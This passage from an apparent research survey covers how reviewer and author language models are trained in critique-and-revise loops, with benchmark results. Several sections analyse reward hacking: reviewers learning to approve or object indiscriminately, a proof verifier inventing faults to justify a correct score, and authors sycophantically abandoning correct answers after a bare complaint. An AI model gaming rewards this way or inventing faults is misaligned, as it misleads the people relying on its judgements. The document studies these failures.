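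Fine-tuning raised the average F1 score of the reviewer's verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6, but it also made the loop spoil a larger share of correct drafts. F1 combines how many programs of each kind the reviewer recognises with how often it is right when it names that kind. Reinforcement learning raised the score only slightly further, to 69.1, but cut the share of correct drafts spoiled from 38% to 11%. The outcome reward therefore changed the effect of the critiques much more than it changed the verdicts.

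On easier problems, CTRL helped mainly by breaking fewer correct programs. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, 77.8% of the drafts were already correct. The untrained reviewer's critiques fixed 3.5% of all programs and broke another 3.5%, leaving the pass rate unchanged. CTRL's critiques fixed 2.4% and broke 1.4%, which raised the pass rate to 78.8%. After five rounds, the pass rate was 78.7% with CTRL and 76.0% with the untrained reviewer.

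The trained reviewer also prompted larger rewrites, which made more programs run out of time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent problems, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of the drafts, although the pass rate still rose from 30.5% to 33.2%. With GPT-4o as the author, CTRL raised the CodeContests pass rate from 20.6% to 23.0%, but on LiveCodeBench it did worse than the untrained reviewer (33.4% against 35.4%).

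### How outcome rewards make reviewers too timid or too critical

The method in *Critique-RL* grew out of failed attempts to train reviewers with outcome rewards alone. Xi and colleagues trained a reviewer based on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the school-level word problems of GSM8K. They had fine-tuned the author, a model of the same size, to follow critiques. They tried three rewards, each based only on whether the draft and the revision were correct.

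| Draft → revision | Revision reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct → correct | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Correct → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CTRL uses the revision reward. The improvement reward is the revision's correctness minus the draft's, and the correction reward is higher for fixing a wrong answer than for preserving a correct one.

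The revision and improvement rewards made the reviewer too conservative. The author spoiled fewer correct drafts, but the share of wrong drafts it repaired hardly rose because the reviewer encouraged it to leave its answers alone. The correction reward made the reviewer too aggressive, and the author repaired more wrong drafts but spoiled no fewer correct ones. Final accuracy was disappointing in both cases.

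The revision and improvement rewards had similar effects, which is unsurprising. For any given draft, they differ by a constant that the critique can't change, so on average they push the reviewer in the same direction.

The precision threshold from the worked case helps explain the two extremes. In that case, objecting increases the revision reward only if the objection is more than 56% likely to be valid, which means the draft is less than 44% likely to be correct. The correction reward penalizes spoiling a draft only a fifth as much as it rewards a repair, so objecting increases this reward whenever the draft is less than 80% likely to be correct.

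Xi and colleagues' author model answered 66% of GSM8K problems correctly without a reviewer. If the rates in the worked example applied there, a reviewer that couldn't tell correct drafts from wrong ones would get the most revision reward by approving every draft and the most correction reward by objecting to every draft. A reviewer can learn either habit more easily than it can learn to find mistakes.

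Better judgement by the reviewer would also increase either reward, but the signal for it is weak because neither reward checks the verdict. At the rates in the worked example, half of false objections still receive the full revision reward because the author keeps its correct answer, and 60% of valid objections receive nothing because the revision fails. In the experiments, all three rewards improved the reviewer's verdicts on one kind of draft and worsened them on the other. A general shift towards approving or objecting would produce this pattern.

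*ReCrit* (2026), which concerns scientific reasoning, gives each of the four outcomes its own value. The largest penalty is for turning a correct answer wrong. The penalty for leaving a wrong answer wrong is small, because a heavier one could teach the model to revise blindly. The reward still depends on what happens to the answer, not on whether a verdict is correct. Training can also erase the differences in size between such rewards. GRPO, as CTRL uses it, divides by the spread of rewards among critiques of the same draft, so a success with a reward of 0.2 counts as much as one with a reward of 1.

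### Rewarding the verdict first

Xi and colleagues' remedy was to reward the verdict directly, in two stages. The verdict reward is 1 if the reviewer is right about whether the draft is correct, and 0 otherwise. The first stage ignores the author's revision and maximises the average of

R_verdict − β · KL(reviewer, fine-tuned reviewer)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the reviewer's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, here the fine-tuned model that training started from. Subtracting it keeps the reviewer from changing too much as training raises its reward.

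The second stage adds the revision reward and maximises the average of

R_revision + β₁ · R_verdict − β₂ · KL(reviewer, stage-one reviewer)

The reviewer now learns to write critiques that lead to correct revisions. The retained verdict reward and the penalty for moving away from the stage-one model keep it from losing the judgement it has already learned. β₁ is 0.2 in the paper's main text and 0.9 in an appendix.

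In the worked case, with β₁ at 0.2, the verdict reward raises the threshold at which an objection is worthwhile for the reviewer only from 44% to 46%. It also gives a less noisy training signal, because the reviewer earns it for a correct verdict whether or not the author keeps its answer or manages to repair it.

The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-7B in both roles on competition mathematics (MATH), GSM8K and multiple-choice algebra problems (AQuA). In each pair, the first figure is final accuracy and the second is the reviewer's discrimination accuracy.

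| Reviewer | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% / – | 75.66% / – | 63.39% / – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.84% / 67.59% | 78.77% / 79.42% | 59.45% / 68.67% |
| CTRL | 53.86% / 71.42% | 81.35% / 83.44% | 64.96% / 71.66% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% / 85.20% | 87.72% / 90.43% | 65.75% / 78.09% |

The CTRL figures come from Xi and colleagues' own run on mathematics. They are a fair test of the outcome reward but a less fair test of CTRL as a whole, because CTRL first fine-tuned its reviewer on critiques that reflected real test results.

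On MATH, a reviewer that always objected would have a discrimination accuracy of 54%, so Critique-RL's 85% is a large improvement. On AQuA, a reviewer that always approved would score 63%. The fine-tuned reviewer scored only 5 points higher and reduced the author's accuracy by 4 points.

The gain in final accuracy over CTRL was 4.5 points on MATH and 6.4 on GSM8K but only 0.8 on AQuA, or two of the test's 254 questions. Discrimination accuracy on AQuA rose by 6 points, but the better verdicts brought the least benefit there. The researchers reported each method's best results from training, which is another reason to disregard small differences.

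### What each part of the reward contributes

Xi and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using the 3-billion-parameter model. The pairs again show final accuracy and discrimination accuracy.

| Training | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 46.1% / 69.3% | 53.5% / 62.2% |
| Stage one only | 45.9% / 78.7% | 54.7% / 68.2% |
| Stage two only | 47.6% / 79.7% | 53.9% / 66.5% |
| Both stages, but no verdict reward or KL penalty in stage two | 47.3% / 77.7% | 53.5% / 61.6% |
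| Both stages, with the improvement reward | 48.2% / 82.6% | 53.9% / 68.4% |
| Both stages, with the correction reward | 47.7% / 82.0% | 54.7% / 68.4% |
| Full method | 48.6% / 82.8% | 56.7% / 69.9% |

The reviewer needed to give good advice as well as accurate verdicts. After stage one, it judged MATH drafts 9 points more accurately than CTRL's reviewer, but the loop's final accuracy was about the same. In one example, the stage-one reviewer detected an error but gave poor advice, and the author's revision was wrong. The stage-two reviewer caught the same error and gave advice that led to a correct answer.

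The verdict reward remained important in the second stage. When the researchers removed it and the KL penalty, discrimination accuracy on AQuA ended at 61.6%, below the 68.2% reached in stage one. When they kept both, the choice of outcome reward changed accuracy on MATH by less than a point. Even the correction reward, which had made the reviewer too aggressive when used alone, worked nearly as well as the others.

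The revision and improvement rewards should have the same effect on average, but their results on AQuA differ by 2.8 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Most of the other differences in the AQuA column are no larger, so the MATH results are better evidence about what each part contributes.

In another test, the researchers supplied the correct verdict on each draft, so the reviewer only had to give useful feedback. All the methods did better, and Critique-RL still led, which suggests that training had improved its feedback as well as its verdicts.

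The researchers also collected 600 critiques that had led to successful repairs and asked GPT-4o to assess them against reference solutions. GPT-4o rated 96.2% of the verdicts as correct and 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. Some critiques therefore received the full revision reward despite a wrong verdict or poor advice. The sample includes only successful repairs, so it doesn't show how often good critiques went unrewarded.

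### Paying for repairs only after a correct verdict

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, reached a similar design from the opposite problem, a reviewer with good verdicts and little influence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to review solutions to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and its verdicts improved from 51.8% to 80.6% accuracy. But accuracy after revision was only 15.0%, compared with 14.5% when the untrained model reviewed its own work. The fine-tuned reviewer often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, or pointed to an error without explaining how to fix it. Their dual reward therefore adds two terms:

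R = R_verdict + λ · R_repair

R_repair is the share of eight revisions that are correct, but it counts only when the draft is wrong and the reviewer has judged it wrong. Because revisions take a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues trained the reviewer on the verdict reward alone for 600 steps (λ = 0) and then on both rewards for 300 steps (λ = 1). Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to 21.2%, compared with 19.6% when the last 300 steps also used the verdict reward alone, so most of the gain over fine-tuning came from the verdict reward. When the author was a stronger version of the same model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the repair reward added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on two other sets of competition problems.

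This reward measures whether the reviewer is right and whether its valid objections lead to repairs. It doesn't measure the capitulation rate, because a false objection gets the same reward whether the author rejects it or gives up a correct answer. It can also encourage too many objections. With a repair rate of 40%, the average reward is 1.4 for objecting to a wrong draft and 1 for approving a correct one. Objecting therefore has the higher expected reward until the draft is 58% likely to be correct, but in the worked case it lowers the loop's accuracy once that likelihood exceeds 44%. A penalty for false objections would lower the 58% threshold.

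A reviewer still gets the verdict reward when it reaches the correct verdict for the wrong reason, but training did improve the reviewer's diagnoses. On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution, the average F1 score rose from 49.7 for the original Qwen model to 68.0, although training used no labels for individual steps.

Later designs also combine verdicts with revisions. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) adds an estimate of a critique's quality, based on several revisions, to a verdict reward. This addition improved both the writing and the judging of answers. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a reviewer for sarcasm detection and rewards feedback only if it produces a verifiable correction. It treats feedback that changes nothing as neutral, so that generic advice earns no reward.

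### Using preferences instead of correctness

Many tasks, such as summarizing news, have no answer key. For news summaries, Xi and colleagues therefore replaced the checker with a separate model that scored each summary. They trained the reviewer both to predict the draft's score and to improve the revision. The reviewer's average error on a ten-point scale fell from 2.77 to 0.98, and the quality of the summaries rose.

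*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) removed the verdict. Its method, refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO), rewards a critique by how often a judge model prefers the resulting revisions to the draft, counting a tie as half a win. For each draft, the reviewer wrote four critiques, and the author wrote five revisions for each critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared every revision with the draft twice, once in each order, because models tend to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers trained reviewers on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code.

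With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reviewer, RCO raised the average preference score, as judged by GPT-4, from 75.8% to 84.3%. Training the same reviewer on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves reduced the score to 72.9%, so a critique that reads well doesn't necessarily help the author. On GSM8K, the authors' drafts were right 42% of the time, and their revisions were right 58% of the time with the untrained reviewer and 71% with RCO. The choice of judge made little difference, except that the score fell to 77.5% when the judge was barely better than chance, with 54% accuracy on a separate test.

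RCO measures whether a judge prefers the revision, but not the false-objection rate. For questions and mathematics, RCO prompts the reviewer to "find problems" with every answer, without asking whether the answer is correct. The reviewer gets only 0.5 when a correct draft stays unchanged, but can get 1 when a rewrite gives the same answer with a fuller explanation, so it can gain by prompting changes even when nothing is wrong. The judge saw a reference answer only for mathematics. On other tasks, it could prefer a persuasive but wrong revision to a correct draft, and the critique that caused the error would get the full reward.

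## Training reviewers to raise fewer false objections

In RCO, reviewers are instructed to "find problems" in every answer, which is one likely source of false objections. Training can also encourage them if most drafts in the training set are flawed, or if the reviewer is rewarded for the correct overall verdict without a check that the faults it names exist. There is good evidence about the effect of prompts but much less about the effect of training data.

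### Why reviewers object too much

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge programs written for more than 700 programming tasks, without running any code. Each task had one correct and one buggy program. With the simplest prompt, the models only had to judge whether the program met the requirement. A longer prompt also required a brief explanation, and the longest required a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

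On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs with the simplest prompt and 120 with the longest, which also asked for an explanation and a fix. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o gave its verdict before writing any explanation, and it must have become stricter because of the request for an explanation and a fix, not because of writing them.

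The effect was weaker in other models. The false-objection rate rose from 26% with the simplest prompt to 36% with the longest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 26% to 34% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral Small 3.1 objected to fewer correct programs when asked for an explanation, but to more when also asked for a fix. Even the simplest prompt produced rates between 26% and 57%, so instructions to find faults can't be the only cause. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

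Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for false objections. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% cited a nonexistent boundary error, and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would prevent few false objections. A misunderstood task can also affect many verdicts at once. When models write verifier programs, *VerifierBench* (2026) attributes 88% to 96% of false rejections to programs that reject every test case for a task.

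Some reviewers err mainly by approving wrong answers, and a penalty for false objections would probably make them worse. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

The argument against training reviewers mostly on flawed drafts is largely theoretical. A reviewer rewarded for each correct verdict benefits from learning how common wrong drafts are. If 80% of the training drafts are wrong, it does best by objecting unless the evidence favours a correct draft by more than four to one. If 80% of the drafts it later reviews are correct, it should object only when the evidence favours an error by more than four to one, so a reviewer that keeps the threshold it learned in training will object far too often.

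McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a code reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly on programs where contractors had inserted bugs. They didn't measure how this mixture affected objections to correct programs. But on code with known bugs, CriticGPT invented fewer faults than ChatGPT, and versions trained only on unmodified code performed much worse. So training on buggy code doesn't have to make a reviewer invent bugs, at least when the people rating its critiques penalize it for doing so.

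DeepSeek used verdict rewards to train a model to grade mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that the model could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing faults to justify it. This loophole exists only for flawed drafts, because an objection to a correct draft makes the verdict wrong. It therefore directly lowers the repair rate. It raises the false-objection rate only if the habit of inventing faults carries over to correct drafts, which Shao and colleagues didn't measure.

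### A stricter threshold or better discrimination

Suppose a reviewer gives each draft a suspicion score and objects when the score passes a threshold. Training can then reduce false objections in two ways. It can raise the threshold, which lowers the false-objection rate (f) but also the detection rate (d), because some wrong drafts no longer pass it. It can also improve discrimination by moving the scores of correct and wrong drafts further apart, so f can fall while d stays the same.

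The table applies this idea to the worked case from the first section, with the author's behaviour unchanged. It assumes that the scores of correct drafts follow one bell curve and those of wrong drafts another, with equal width.

| Reviewer | f | d | Precision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 30% | 72% | 37% | 73.7% |
| Original | 20% | 60% | 43% | 76.8% |
| Higher threshold | 10% | 43% | 52% | 79.4% |
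| Much higher threshold | 5% | 29% | 59% | 80.3% |
| Better discrimination | 10% | 60% | 60% | 80.8% |
| Better discrimination and a higher threshold | 5% | 46% | 70% | 81.6% |

Changing the threshold alone can raise this loop's accuracy to at most 80.6%, barely above the 80% the author scores without review. At that point the reviewer objects to only 18% of wrong drafts. Better discrimination raises the maximum to 81.7%. Precision rises in both cases, so a developer has to measure f and d separately, before and after training, to tell which change occurred.

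McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT an adjustable threshold. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques of each program, scored each critique's quality with a model trained on human ratings, added a bonus for each passage the critique flagged, and picked the critique with the highest total. With a larger bonus, the system picked longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

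Training also changed how well CriticGPT distinguished real bugs from false ones. Without the search, it was more precise than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and it caught more of the known bugs. It was also more precise than the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training, but it could be less thorough. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. The researchers said they didn't know which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding false reports would help human raters most.

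The number of repeated checks can also set how strict a reviewer is. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a system that rejects a proof if any of several runs flags an error. Each extra run can only add objections, so the system misses fewer errors but rejects more correct proofs.

### Penalising unnecessary objections

The most direct remedy is to penalize false objections during training. *CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for question answering with retrieved documents. The author model was Search-R1, which is trained to search for evidence before it answers. The reviewer reads the question, the search steps and the answer. It then gives a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure), the location of any error, a reason and a suggested fix.

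A stronger model with access to the reference answer wrote several critiques of each attempt. The majority verdict became the training label, and the best critique that agreed with it became the reference critique. Xiao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the reviewer on the format, then trained it with GRPO in two stages.

The first stage uses a reward called Conservative Judgement Alignment (CJA). It contains a small reward for the right format, a penalty for empty or generic critiques, and a reward for the verdict:

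| Label | Reviewer approves | Reviewer objects | Reviewer is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Wrong answer | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Another row, with values close to zero, covers answers that the stronger model labelled unsure.

With these numbers, approving an answer that is wrong with probability p earns 0.7 − p on average, and objecting to it earns 1.5p − 1. Objecting therefore earns more only when p exceeds 68%. This CJA threshold is higher than the 50% that would result from a reward that treats all correct verdicts alike and all wrong verdicts alike. It is also higher than the 56% above which objecting raises the loop's accuracy in the worked case.

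"Unsure" is never the best verdict under this reward for an answer that is either correct or wrong, although Xiao and colleagues describe the reward as allowing the reviewer to abstain under uncertainty. "Unsure" always earns −0.1, while the better of the other two verdicts earns at least 0.02 on average. The share of "unsure" verdicts fell during training, as expected from these rewards.

The second stage keeps the verdict reward, as Critique-RL does, and adds rewards for the location, reason and fix. The reviewer receives these only when its verdict is correct. The rewards for the reason and fix depend on how many words the critique shares with the reference critique.

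Xiao and colleagues trained the reviewer on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and tested it on HotpotQA and four other question sets. The last column of the table estimates the detection rate if the untrained reviewer had only raised its threshold enough to match the trained reviewer's false-objection rate. The estimate uses the same bell curves as the earlier table.

| Questions | f, untrained → trained | d, untrained → trained | d from a higher threshold alone |
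|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 17.0% → 5.0% | 30.1% → 16.7% | 11.3% |
| Natural Questions | 10.9% → 5.9% | 31.1% → 17.6% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA | 9.2% → 2.7% | 31.8% → 16.2% | 14.2% |
| ASQA | 11.9% → 4.5% | 36.6% → 20.3% | 19.5% |
| PopQA | 15.5% → 4.7% | 35.8% → 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Average | 12.9% → 4.6% | 33.1% → 17.7% | 16.2% |

Most of the fall in false objections came from a stricter threshold for objecting. Discrimination clearly improved on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, but the gains elsewhere were small. On Natural Questions, the trained reviewer did slightly worse than raising the threshold alone would have.

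The trained reviewer also missed considerably more errors. About 58% of the answers were correct before review, so for every 100 answers it raised about five fewer false objections and six or seven fewer valid ones. If the author's behaviour stays the same, this change raises accuracy only when the capitulation rate is more than about 1.3 times the repair rate. Xiao and colleagues argue that missed errors generally do less harm than false alarms. Their untrained reviewer does seem to have been harmful, since it lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 46.8% on HotpotQA and from 51.6% to 48.4% on Natural Questions.

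With a reviewer trained only on CJA, accuracy was 48.8% on HotpotQA, almost the same as without review, and 53.3% on Natural Questions. Training the reviewer on both stages raised these figures to 50.6% and 57.5%. Making the reviewer more cautious mainly restored the accuracy lost to review, while better diagnoses produced most of the gain. Across all five datasets, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points over the author alone.

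The paper's repair figures don't fit these scores. It reports that the loop corrected 38.9% of the wrong HotpotQA answers, which would have raised accuracy by about 20 points before any losses. The actual gain was 2 points, and false objections to 5% of correct answers can't explain the difference. The accuracy scores are therefore better evidence than the reported repair rates.

### Checking whether the claimed faults exist

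Scoring a critique by its overlap with a reference rewards similar wording, whether or not the fault is real. Shao and colleagues instead trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check the verifier's claims against the proof.

They began with a verifier that scores proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching them. With s as the expert's score and s′ as the verifier's, the reward was:

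R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Mathematicians then rated the verifier's written analyses, also from 0 to 1, according to whether the faults it reported existed and justified its score. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to reproduce these ratings, and continued training the verifier with a new reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format checks that the output has the required parts, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the formula multiplies the terms, a correct score no longer compensates for invented faults. The table shows some outcomes for analyses in the right format when the meta-verifier judges them correctly.

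| Proof's true score | Verifier's analysis | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5 and names real faults | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5 and names only invented faults | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 1 and names no faults | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Scores it 0.5 and names only invented faults | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | Scores it 1 and names no faults | 1 | 1 |

The new reward closes the loophole on flawed proofs and doubles the loss for a mild false objection to a correct proof. It can also encourage the verifier to approve proofs with minor errors. If the verifier can't locate a minor error, it earns 0.5 by approving the proof and nothing by reporting the wrong error. The meta-verifier doesn't correct for this, because it is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score term penalises missed errors, and it removes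 the whole reward for approving a fatally flawed proof but only half if the errors are minor.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its scores remained equally accurate. The meta-verifier supplied both these quality ratings and the training reward, so part of the increase may come from analyses that earn higher ratings without being more truthful. Ratings by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the method improved the stated reasons more than the verdicts, although Shao and colleagues don't report false objections and missed errors separately. In a review loop, the most likely benefit is a higher repair rate.

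Meta-verification also helped to label new training proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof was labelled correct. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It limits the damage from false objections during repeated checking, because an objection counts only if a second check confirms it.

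The finished system shows that strict checking can still let good proofs through. For hard problems, it searched until a proof passed 64 checks without an objection. If each check independently had a 5% chance of raising a false objection, a correct proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. Expert graders still judged the system's proofs complete for 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition. But the system could choose from many candidate proofs, so this success doesn't establish a low false-objection rate for correct proofs in general.

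### Challenging the review before the author sees it

A developer can also have a second model check the reviewer's claims while the loop runs. *Adversarial Review* tests a protocol that does this without training. Its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the author, the reviewer and a critic of the review, with a different prompt for each role.

The protocol has two loops. In the inner loop, the program stays fixed while the reviewer writes a review and the critic checks it for false claims and missed bugs. The reviewer responds, and the exchange continues until they agree or reach five rounds. In the outer loop, the author receives the agreed review and revises the program, and the inner loop runs again on the new version. The process ends when the reviewer and critic agree at once that the program has no faults.

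On 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, Adversarial Review solved 87%, compared with 77% for both a single-reviewer loop and the author alone. Seven of the roughly ten additional problems it solved were hard. Two reviewers working independently scored 75%, so adding a second reviewer wasn't enough by itself to improve the score. But the single-reviewer loop allowed only one revision, while Adversarial Review allowed several, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the critic from the effect of further attempts.

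Adversarial Review did less well when the reviews themselves were tested. A judge model compared reviews of 100 real code changes with the comments of human reviewers. A single reviewer had an F1 score of 0.495 for matching comments, and Adversarial Review had 0.457. In one case, the critic accepted the reviewer's tentative concerns and added another of its own, and the judge classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

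The researchers then changed the prompts so that the critic had to support a disagreement with specific code or state that it had only a general concern. In response to a general concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed the bug or drop the claim. With this rule, F1 rose to 0.533. The researchers designed the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other code. F1 also penalizes both missed bugs and invented ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from fewer false objections.

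On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Adversarial Review fixed 75.2% and the author alone fixed 71.6%. The comparison didn't include a single-reviewer loop. Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as much text as the author alone. The critic also failed to reject some false objections. In one task, the author needed to add a single option to a function that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related reading function, and the critic didn't reject the question as irrelevant. The author added code for that case, and the new version failed the tests. Working alone, the author had solved the task with a smaller change.

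The paper suggests that records of such disagreements could later be used for training. A reviewer could then learn to drop claims that would fail the challenge, so the critic wouldn't have to run every time.

### Precision in deployed code review

Developers ignore reviewers that raise too many false alarms, so companies have favoured precision in their products. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its Codex programming models. They deliberately accepted a modest loss of recall (the share of real bugs found) in return for more reliable comments. They don't give a numerical target for precision. Instead, they weigh the expected value of each comment:

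P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth showing only if it is expected to save more time than it takes up. Suppose catching a bug saves two hours, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. The comment must then be more than 40% likely to be correct. If the problem would take only half an hour to fix later, the comment saves no time overall, even if it is certain to be right. The right threshold therefore depends on the importance of the bug as well as the reviewer's confidence. OpenAI lets users adjust it with instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible.

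Trębacz and colleagues also found that GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole code repository and could run programs. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. Extra computation during review mostly reduced false alarms, since even a small amount was enough to find many of the known serious bugs.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate differs from precision because a programmer can ignore a valid comment or act on a wrong one. The reviewer commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a revision.

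The product described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* filters its findings with a second check, much as meta-verification does. Several agents search a code change for bugs, then verify the bugs to remove false positives. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be higher because engineers may not mark every finding they disagree with. The announcement doesn't include a figure for missed bugs. Reviews are expensive, typically costing $15 to $25 each, and take about 20 minutes.

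Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI make the opposite trade-off in the automated checks used to train models that write code, tolerating false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. They warn that using the same verifier for training and for deployed review risks failure in both, because a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive verifier may write overly cautious code.

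## Training authors to weigh critiques

However selective a reviewer becomes, some of its objections will be false, and how often they lead to the loss of a correct answer depends on how the author responds. Ordinary training for a task doesn't necessarily teach an author to handle such objections. In one chemistry study, a model's drafts improved at every stage of training, but it kept abandoning correct answers in response to complaints that gave no reasons.

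### Authors that give way to a bare complaint

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They first fine-tuned it on explanations by a larger model, Kimi K3. They then had it write several solutions to each training problem and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Finally, they applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to pairs of its solutions, one correct and one incorrect. Accuracy on 5,000 test reactions rose from 31.0% after the first stage to 38.9% after the second and 42.8% after the third.

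None of these stages taught the model to respond to feedback. To test how it would respond, the researchers returned each answer with the same message, whether the answer was right or wrong. The model could see its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. In each pair below, the first figure is the share of correct answers that became wrong, and the second is the share of wrong answers that became correct.

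| What followed the first answer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review it | 5.7% / 1.3% | 3.2% / 1.1% | 3.6% / 1.8% |
| "There may be an issue with it" | 10.6% / 2.8% | 7.8% / 2.9% | 11.7% / 3.9% |
| Statement that it is incorrect | 31.0% / 6.3% | 21.5% / 6.0% | 32.3% / 6.4% |
| No message, problem solved afresh | 41.8% / 17.2% | 28.0% / 17.7% | 25.1% / 17.4% |

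Compared with the neutral request, telling the author its answer was incorrect lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points after the first training stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after the third. Preference optimisation, the third stage, is partly responsible, since the capitulation rate rose from 21.5% to 32.3% during it. But the rate had already been 31.0% after the first stage. Across training, the loss grew mostly because a more accurate author has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. With the first stage's rates of capitulation and correction and the third stage's accuracy, the loss would be about 7.6 points.

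At the final rates, review would help only if the share of bare complaints that were valid exceeded the precision threshold k / (k + r), which is 83%. If the author instead solved the problem again from scratch after every complaint, the threshold would drop to 59%, because the author would keep more of its correct answers and fix almost three times as many wrong ones.

It is unclear why preference optimisation made the author more compliant. An automatic check of the predicted product chose the preferred solutions, so this case doesn't fit the mechanism described in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), in which biased human raters can train a model to put agreement with the user ahead of correctness. Aneesh and colleagues suggest that the model never learned when and how to revise. Only 11% of Kimi K3's explanations contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and the student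 used them almost as rarely. Not having learned to revise could explain why the student corrected so few wrong answers, but not why it capitulated more after preference optimisation, since it used such phrases about as often before that stage as after it.

The researchers tested feedback on only one model and trained it once. They didn't test how the original Qwen model responds to feedback, so it's unclear whether training created the weakness. The scorer also counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the losses may come from formatting errors.

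### Learning to revise without a reviewer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, and much of the later work on rewarding revision builds on it. The model answers a problem, reads a fixed instruction that says there might be an error and asks it to correct the error "if any", and answers again without an outside reviewer. This tests resistance to false objections only indirectly, because the instruction says every draft might contain an error, but no one argues that a particular step is wrong.

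The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful repairs, plus correct answers followed by correct ones | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
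| Wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus correct answers followed by correct ones | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful repairs changed even more correct answers to wrong ones than the original model did. Adding examples in which a correct answer is followed by another correct one prevented most of this damage but also led to fewer repairs, and in one case the model stopped correcting anything.

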